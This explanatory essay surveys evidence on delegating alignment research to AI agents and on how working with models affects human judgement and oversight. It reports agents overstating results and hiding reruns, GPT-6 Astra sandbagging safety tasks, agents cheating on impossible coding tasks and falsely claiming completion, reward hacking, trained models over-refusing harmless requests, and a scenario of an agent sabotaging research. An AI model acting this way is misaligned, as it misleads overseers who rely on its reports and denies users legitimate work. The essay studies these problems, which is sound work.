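Both agents nevertheless wrote as though they had succeeded. They had rerun nearly identical training many times, so a useless method could look better by chance, and the transcripts show that both recognised this. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which removes part of the reason for delegating it.

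Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially copying the human technique without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Even with the right idea, the agents struggled to make it work.

Like the AAR studies, this test had a numerical score, so a clear target doesn't guarantee success. The results may differ because Owen and Bye required something new that would improve on a strong baseline, while Chen and colleagues' agents mostly adapted known methods to small models with obvious flaws. This is only one task, but it suggests that people can delegate less than the phrase "anything measurable" implies.

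In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the numerical target. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked for a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and its own processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

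The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors started with. One agent also found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, a result that interested a reviewer.

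The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas when the first experiments, small tests on hand-made or synthetic data, failed, and they never seriously returned to those ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the tabular model, found that none worked, and decided that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

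The agents could send drafts to a reviewing model, but its feedback didn't save the projects. The model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. However, it listed the fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. A human supervisor who read those early reviews might well have told the agent to do so, though Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this.

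They also found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and published negative results. A plausible reason is that the agents had no score to raise over repeated runs. If so, giving agents a metric makes research easy to delegate but also gives them something to game.

Two AI-written papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, neither paper was a borderline case, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software ran into nearly all the same problems. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team plans to run such tests regularly because better training and software may overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgement.

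### Benchmarks for delegated safety research

If agents are good at only some safety research, people need to know which parts before they delegate. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes one large benchmark to find out. It would contain "number-go-up" tasks with results anyone can measure, such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks. frmsaul argues that people could give such tasks even to a model they don't trust, because the results are easy to verify. That would free researchers for harder questions, such as which numbers are worth raising.

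Existing benchmarks such as AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench each cover one aspect of safety research. Researchers could use a broad benchmark to decide which tasks to hand to which model, and frmsaul hopes that AI companies would compete for the highest score on it.

The benchmark might also reveal *sandbagging*, or performing badly on purpose. As frmsaul notes, OpenAI has already disclosed that it caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. A low score alone wouldn't show whether a model was sandbagging or unable to do the work, but it would be more suspicious if the model did well on similar tasks unrelated to safety.

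Wen and colleagues' experience gives some reason to doubt that easy verification makes untrusted agents safe to use. Their task had a simple numerical score, and the agents still cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. Competition would add pressure to do well on the benchmark, regardless of the effect on safety research outside it.

### Where people's decisions changed the result

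Chen and colleagues measured how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks. They let one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of several. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). They then ran three teams on jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. The same kind of agent therefore produced either a general improvement or a narrow one, depending on what people chose to measure.

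Rules for disqualifying results mattered just as much. In another experiment, twelve agents spent seven days working on all ten safety problems at once, using a model with 32 billion parameters. The best submission overall scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the resulting model refused harmless requests more often than the untrained one. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Excessive refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections. The researchers had expected this problem and added the rule against it beforehand. Without that rule, they would have picked the model that scored 48.0, partly because it refused more requests.

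People also influenced the outcome by limiting what the agents could try, which sometimes made the results worse. On sycophancy, agents that could use only the plainest form of training closed 4.5% of the gap, even with complete freedom over the data, while agents without that limit closed 26.4%. Detailed human ideas for methods, by contrast, made no measurable difference in the 60 runs that tested them.

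In these studies, people kept control through the targets, the tests and the power to throw results out. But models did much of the judging in those tests. In the main Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and graded the responses. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agents submitted 340 versions that were scored, each on 548 test conversations, or about 186,000 in total. People can read only a small sample of those, and on hard-to-supervise tasks they might miss errors even in the conversations they read.

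## Whether people and models together do better work

Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started with an extra idea from a human researcher. Few studies compare people and AI together with AI alone in this way. Most compare people who have a model with people who don't, which can show that the model helps but not that the person still adds anything.

### Helping a person and outperforming the model

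Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the two comparisons separate names. *Human augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Human-AI synergy* means that the two together do better than either would alone. They describe an experiment in which people classified items after seeing an AI system's prediction, and two of its tasks turned out very differently:

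| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the model's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have scored even higher by accepting every prediction without reading the reviews.

Suppose, for example, that an AI classifies 100 reviews as genuine or fake and gets 73 right. With only two possible answers, a person who overrules the AI either corrects a mistake or spoils a right answer. If they overrule it twelve times, correcting four mistakes and spoiling eight right answers, the total falls to 73 + 4 − 8 = 69. Overruling the AI is therefore expected to help only on reviews where it is more likely to be wrong than right, and the person needs some way to recognise them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are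 worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. In the bird task, people were better than the AI and apparently knew when to ignore it.

A lower score isn't always a reason to remove the person. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation can be the right measure when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when the AI doesn't share human values. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a laboratory could sensibly accept 69% instead of 73% if it had evidence that the reviewer reliably caught the few mistakes that would be disastrous.

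### What hundreds of experiments found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare accuracy in one experiment with, say, writing quality in another, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

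Across 370 effect sizes, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 on average. But people and AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone, by an average of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small difference by the usual conventions.

The losses came from *decision tasks*, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In *creation tasks*, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, the combination did better (*g* = 0.19). That estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks involve a lot of routine filling-in that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between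 the two answers.

Alignment research includes both creation tasks, such as writing fifty scenarios that might tempt a model to lie, and decision tasks, such as judging whether a particular transcript shows a lie. A reviewer's work is closer to the second kind.

Relative ability mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. If this pattern holds for research, a way of working that helps today could lead to worse results than the model would get alone once it becomes better than the researcher.

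Experimenters who compare a team with the better of the person or the model working alone learn which is better only by testing both. A researcher starting a new project usually doesn't know which is better, so the average loss in these comparisons is somewhat larger than what a real team gives up by working together.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated it for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier studies. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second comparison uses only 171 effect sizes because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The analysis also excludes papers that haven't passed peer review, which probably leaves out most experiments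 with the newest models.

The newer evidence is more encouraging about dividing the work, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. The newer result is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways that affect the results.

*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of delegated research. AI agents searched for studies, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. In what they call a sanity check, the human authors checked 30 papers at each of three stages. They also had an agent from a different model family review a larger sample. The results agree with their earlier analysis, which people did conventionally. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if someone had also extracted a large part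 of the new data by hand.

### Measured speed and felt speed

Much of machine-learning research is programming, so trials with software developers are relevant, though they mostly measure speed. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that AI features cut completion time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

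A year later, a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks from those projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which was mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

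The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it.

Those models are now far out of date, so the slowdown is very weak evidence about current ones. The mistaken impressions are more worrying, because most claims about faster research still depend on what people say about their own work.

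METR (2026) had difficulty updating the measurement with a new trial, which began in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with anything from a substantial time saving to a 9% slowdown.

By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

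Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and two that take twenty hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten tasks would take 120 hours by hand and 84 hours with AI, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse. Hours became hard to count too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions that deliberately lean towards high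 values.

The trial also wasn't designed to measure quality. Some developers said the code they wrote with AI differed in quality or in how much testing and documentation it had. In research, these differences could matter more than speed, since a team may lose weeks to a quick experiment with a hidden bug.

### What researchers say about their own speed-up

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they rely on people's impressions, which can be mistaken. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

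The medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, when the questions were about the value of the work. One question asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it isn't very important to the project.

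Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public results of the work for only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They are perhaps the group most like safety researchers, and they may have less to gain from AI because their tasks are different. They also know about the developers who felt faster while working more slowly. METR leans towards the explanation that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but it can't rule out that they overcorrected.

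AI companies run similar surveys and report them in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. METR notes that the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the card for Claude Mythos reported a poll of 130 people on Slack. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of everything they now do with AI and estimate how long it would take by hand. Such an estimate would include all the time needed to build the dashboard by hand, although nobody would have built it without AI.

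Anthropic also makes an overall judgement about whether its models are dramatically speeding up AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for this and was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". However, a model could be far from replacing staff and still make a large difference to a team by working well with them.

None of these trials or surveys compared the quality of alignment research that people did with and without AI. To make that comparison, a team would have to give similar research questions to people alone, agents alone and people with agents, and then have reviewers judge the results without knowing which group produced them. This would be expensive, and the team would probably have trouble finding researchers willing to join the group without AI.

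### A proof that people checked and rewrote

It is easier to see who contributed what in mathematics. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost, such as the cheapest way to connect a group of towns by cable. An algorithm for finding one runs in linear time if its running time grows at most in proportion to the number of links. A linear-time algorithm that makes random choices already existed. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best algorithm without random choices was extremely close to linear. Its running time had an extra factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could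 build, so the new result, a linear-time algorithm without random choices, matters much more for theory than for laying cable.

The main difficulty is determining how many times an algorithm must compare the costs of two links. If the links form a single ring, the cheapest network leaves out only the most expensive link, and finding it among *m* links takes *m* − 1 comparisons. In a general network the rings overlap, and nobody knew whether a number of comparisons proportional to *m* would always be enough without random choices. Khanna and colleagues proved that it is. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had shown years earlier that such a proof would also settle the running time, so the new proof completed an argument that people had started.

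The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson quotes the paper's statement that AI had "entirely generated" them "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three authors then carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it.

Other researchers built on the result almost immediately. Eriksson calculated that the number of comparisons was at most 944*m*. Before the end of November, Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapted part of the original argument to reduce this limit to less than 5.824*m*. For a network with a million links, the guaranteed maximum fell from 944 million comparisons to under 6 million. Bosagh Zadeh also proved that some networks require more than 1.641*m* comparisons, so there is little room for improvement.

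By the standard of synergy, it's unclear what the people added to the discovery. Nobody reported running the model on the same problem without them, and by their own account they contributed few of the ideas. They mostly turned the proof into one that others could trust and use. Without that work, a proof can be nearly unusable. When OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards it for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The proof came with a certificate from Lean, the proof checker, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that nobody yet appeared to understand it.

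People can also contribute more before the model starts. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) studies how much information is needed to prove that a cut dividing a network in two has the lowest possible total weight. The author had a proof for networks in which every pair of points is linked, and GPT-6 Astra extended it to networks in general. For a related algorithm, the author got the starting idea from a conversation with a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, and asked the model to try it. Claude Opus 5.5 then did most of the translation of the results into Lean, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the code after each session. Because the author chose the direction and had already solved a special case, there is more reason to think that the author and the models achieved something neither would have done alone. But this too is an author's account of one project, with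 no comparison to a person or model working alone.

### Why alignment research is harder to divide this way

A proof that a model finds after 999 failed attempts is as valid as one it finds on the first try. But if a model tries a thousand training methods in an alignment experiment, the best one may have scored highest by luck. A reviewer has to know about the other 999 to judge the result, and checking the finished paper is not enough, because the agents that Owen and Bye tested left out or played down this kind of information.

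People had also agreed on the question long before the model answered it. Computer scientists all define a minimum spanning tree the same way, so a correct proof of the theorem tells them what they wanted to know. Alignment researchers often still have to choose what to measure, and if they choose badly, even a flawless answer could mislead them.

Proof checking also avoids most of the errors that lowered the scores in the hotel-review task, where people replaced right answers with wrong ones. A mathematician who doubts a step has to say what is wrong with it. If the doubt is mistaken, the model or a colleague can fill in the missing detail, and the right answer is kept. For long proofs, Lean can check every step, which Aaronson considers a much higher standard than journals normally require.

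Crisp alignment tasks, such as coding an experiment, allow similar checks. But suppose a model judges that a transcript shows an innocent mistake, and the researcher thinks it shows deception. Neither can settle the disagreement by pointing to a faulty step, and often no one finds out later who was right. If the researcher overrules the model, they have no score to check whether they corrected an error or spoiled a right answer.

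## How working with a model affects a researcher's judgement

When a researcher and a model disagree about whether a transcript shows deception, the researcher often has only their own judgement to rely on. But working with a model can change that judgement. In experiments, people have accepted a model's mistakes, shifted their opinions towards the model's and learned less about the work it did for them, though some ways of working avoided much of this. The participants were mostly doctors, programmers and members of the public, and many of their tasks had known answers, so the results apply to alignment research only indirectly.

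### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from several fields, focusing on software that helps doctors make decisions. Most of the research showed that such software improves performance overall, but people often overlooked the new errors it introduced. For example, a doctor using it might go from 80 correct diagnoses in 100 to 88 by fixing eleven mistakes and making three new ones.

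Dratsch and colleagues measured the errors that AI suggestions can introduce, in a study that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience reduced this effect, but very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

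Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 28 points.

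However, no group in this trial worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may be due to good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second.

Alignment researchers study the ways models fail, so they may be more suspicious than these doctors, but their work is also harder to check. A researcher can reread a transcript in a few minutes but might need a week to check a claim about what happens inside a model. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took even a little extra effort.

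Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. A researcher can avoid this by grading a sample of transcripts before looking at the model's grades. This takes little time for transcripts, but forming an independent view of a long argument may mean redoing most of the work.

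Another remedy is to show people which advice to check more carefully. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

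This result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. If all four models shared a mistaken assumption about scheming, none of them would flag it and the light would be green.

### Opinions that shift while writing

A person can also come to agree with a model without asking for its advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to argue one side. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts.

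The posts leaned towards the assistant's side, which is not very surprising, because the writers could use its wording. But the writers' own survey answers also shifted. The survey came after the writing task, so it doesn't show how long the shift lasted.

Two later experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 participants in total, again found that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Participants wrote about public issues while the assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their text. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News. The Transmitter reports that neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards made a difference. Most had found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

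Warnings did work in a different setting. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. All of them began with a view that most orthodox economists reject, and the model had instructions to change their minds while remaining truthful. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing political party.

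The difference may arise because a conversation presents the model's argument openly, whereas an autocomplete suggestion appears as the next few words of one's own sentence. The warnings in the second experiment reduced trust without necessarily improving judgement, since they made people more resistant to a view that most economists hold.

Loom resembles the autocomplete experiments more than the conversations, since the user builds a text out of passages the model offers. But the participants in those experiments were members of the public, and the researchers had biased the assistants on purpose. Alignment researchers know their subject much better, and usually nobody has set up their model to push a particular theory. Its output may still favour one, as Demski found when Claude kept recommending Constitutional AI. Researchers may also have no settled opinion on questions such as how likely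 a given kind of training is to produce scheming.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that attitudes can shift even when people only read what an AI wrote, so avoiding co-writing may not be enough. A change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model may have offered a good argument. To check whether an argument changed their mind, a researcher could write down their view and their reasons before a session and again afterwards. If the conclusion has changed but the reasons haven't, something other than an argument probably changed it.

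This comparison would miss a problem that The Transmitter also describes. In experiments, people trusted flattering responses more and often called the models "objective", even when the models only echoed their views. A researcher could therefore finish a session with the same opinion as before but far too much confidence in it.

### Losing understanding and skill

A researcher has to understand an agent's experiment to notice a mistake in it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people gain that kind of understanding when AI helps with the work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with the library, and a randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took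 a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. More than half the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse at every level of experience.

The largest gap was on debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors. This is the most worrying part of the result for human control, since supervising an agent depends more on spotting faulty code than on writing code.

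Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
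| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked the assistant only about concepts and fixed their own errors took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But the groups were very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so more curious people may have both asked better questions and learned more.

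Trials in education assigned the kind of help at random. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those given an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems than students who never had it, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large effect. The two trials taught very different skills, so comparing them can't prove that the division of work caused the difference in results, but the contrast fits the pattern in the table.

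Elite programmers are a closer match for expert researchers. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to entrants in two international contests that ban AI. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in skill, because one uses AI to practise better and the other uses it instead of practising. The data are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting the first kind of programmer and excluding the second. However, the data are observational, so programmers who were already stronger may have used AI differently.

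A senior alignment researcher who lets an agent handle an unfamiliar library may lose nothing important, because they learned to judge experiments long ago. The risk is greater for people entering the field now. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than their chat assistant did, since an agent doesn't require the user to think through each question. In their early pilots, 25% to 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

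### Looser supervision with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of everyday work to study how people supervise Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked permission for each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between one stop and the next.

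Experienced users can give an agent more permission in advance than new users do and still interrupt it more often. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse permission, which doesn't count as an interruption, but an experienced user who has already given permission has to interrupt. Experienced users may also have learned which signs of trouble are worth acting on. Anthropic concludes that they are still monitoring the agent, and argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters rather than approving every action.

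The numbers are also compatible with weaker supervision. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 out of 100 turns. A new user catches nine of these mistakes, five by refusing permission and four by interrupting. An experienced user lets the agent run and catches seven, all by interrupting. Interruptions rise from four to seven, but missed mistakes also rise, from one to three. Anthropic would need to know how many mistakes each group missed to tell whether experienced users monitor well. The Decoder was more sceptical than Anthropic, stressing that experienced users grant much more freedom without stepping in much more often.

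Requiring people to approve every step doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

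Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Still, the decline within a session suggests that repetition makes people less attentive. A researcher who has approved fifty sound steps in an agent's experiment may barely read the next one.

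People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must have reflected preference, but they show that people were at least considering the plan. For an alignment project, this is a reason to require human review of the choice of hypothesis or metric instead of every command.

Expertise also seems to help people direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Experts gave the agent more to do, with about 12 actions per instruction compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, and novices 4%. (Claude judged who was an expert, partly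 by whether the user corrected Claude or the other way round, so the comparison is somewhat circular.)

Alignment researchers use the same kind of agent, so these habits are relevant to their coding work. They are less informative about the rest of their work, because users know to step in when a program crashes, but an agent can misread a transcript or draw too strong a conclusion from it without anything crashing.

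### Absorption in long sessions

Long sessions with a base model can also affect the user emotionally. In a comment on *Cyborgism*, Flipnash warned that when the barrier between a user's thoughts and the generated text disappears, what the characters say can hurt. A base model may generate almost anything, and it tends to continue a gloomy text in the same tone. Flipnash advised steering such a text towards solutions and getting enough sleep, particularly for users who "feel the weight of the world" on their shoulders.

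janus replied that seeing several continuations at once broke part of the immersion. Things that felt true still had an effect, for better or for worse.

This protection also depends on the continuations differing from each other. If eight continuations all describe alignment as hopeless, the researcher may mistake their agreement for independent evidence. The co-writing experiments tested assistants that favoured one side, so they don't show whether offering several suggestions at once would protect people's opinions.

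janus expected the experience to become more enthralling and more troubling as models improved, and thought that only psychologically resilient people should work this way. The main psychological danger, in janus's view, was the kind that Flipnash had described. Someone else in the thread warned that simulators can be addictive for people trying to escape the real world. janus didn't expect this to happen to most people who set out to make progress on alignment, partly because the experience is disturbing as well as fun and keeps reminding them why the problem matters. janus also thought that the method carried less risk of emotional attachment than long conversations with a chatbot, which presents one stable character.

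Another commenter, by contrast, had felt "most completely myself" when intertwining their thoughts with an AI's, as if it opened up parts of their mind they hadn't known about. This may well have been a real benefit, but a person might feel the same way if the model had gradually changed their opinions. Most participants in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice that their opinions had shifted.

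These reports come from people who sought out long sessions and chose to write about them, so they can't show how common absorption is. But unlike most of the experiments, they describe people using a model to think about alignment. To check whether a session has affected their judgement, a researcher could leave the text for a few days, then reread it alongside the branches they rejected.

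## What human review catches and misses

Even a clear-headed, experienced reviewer can approve a false result if it rests on a mistake that experts usually miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research by AI agents will contain many such mistakes, even if no agent intends to deceive. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because people can test much of alignment research by experiment and use what they learn to get better at checking the rest. AI help has sometimes improved people's verdicts in experiments, but the gains are uneven, and most of the questions had known answers.

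### How honest research can lead to false confidence

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that builds a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. The current agent and a team of human researchers study how to align the next one. They produce an overall safety assessment, and if it shows a low enough risk of scheming, the company deploys the next agent, which then helps assess its successor. People do less of the work in each round.

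Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that looks convincing but contains a serious mistake nobody notices, so that the company releases a misaligned agent believing it is safe. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent could be scheming and sabotage the research. Or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, though the company would then at least know it has a problem.

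Their argument goes like this:

1. Researchers can't safely give an advanced agent chances to do serious harm, so they rely on alignment proxies, and someone has to judge how relevant these are.
2. Someone also has to combine many such results into one estimate, although the same mistake may affect several of them.
3. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks. Agents that learn from human feedback pick up the flaws, and reviewers with the same flaws approve the results.
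4. The final assessment can therefore be wrong because a study is wrong, or because people combined sound studies in the wrong way.

Early on, people still make most of the important judgements, such as whether a result is likely to hold outside the experiment and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Later, agents propose the metrics, optimise them and write the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human researchers at this stage to a funding body that evaluates the output of its grants. A flaw in a metric that an agent invented would affect every experiment that used it.

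There is good evidence that agents make mistakes and misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed them in 29% of samples. But the testers caught this behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their argument is mainly a prediction about harder tasks and more capable agents.

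### Why an agent's errors may be harder to spot

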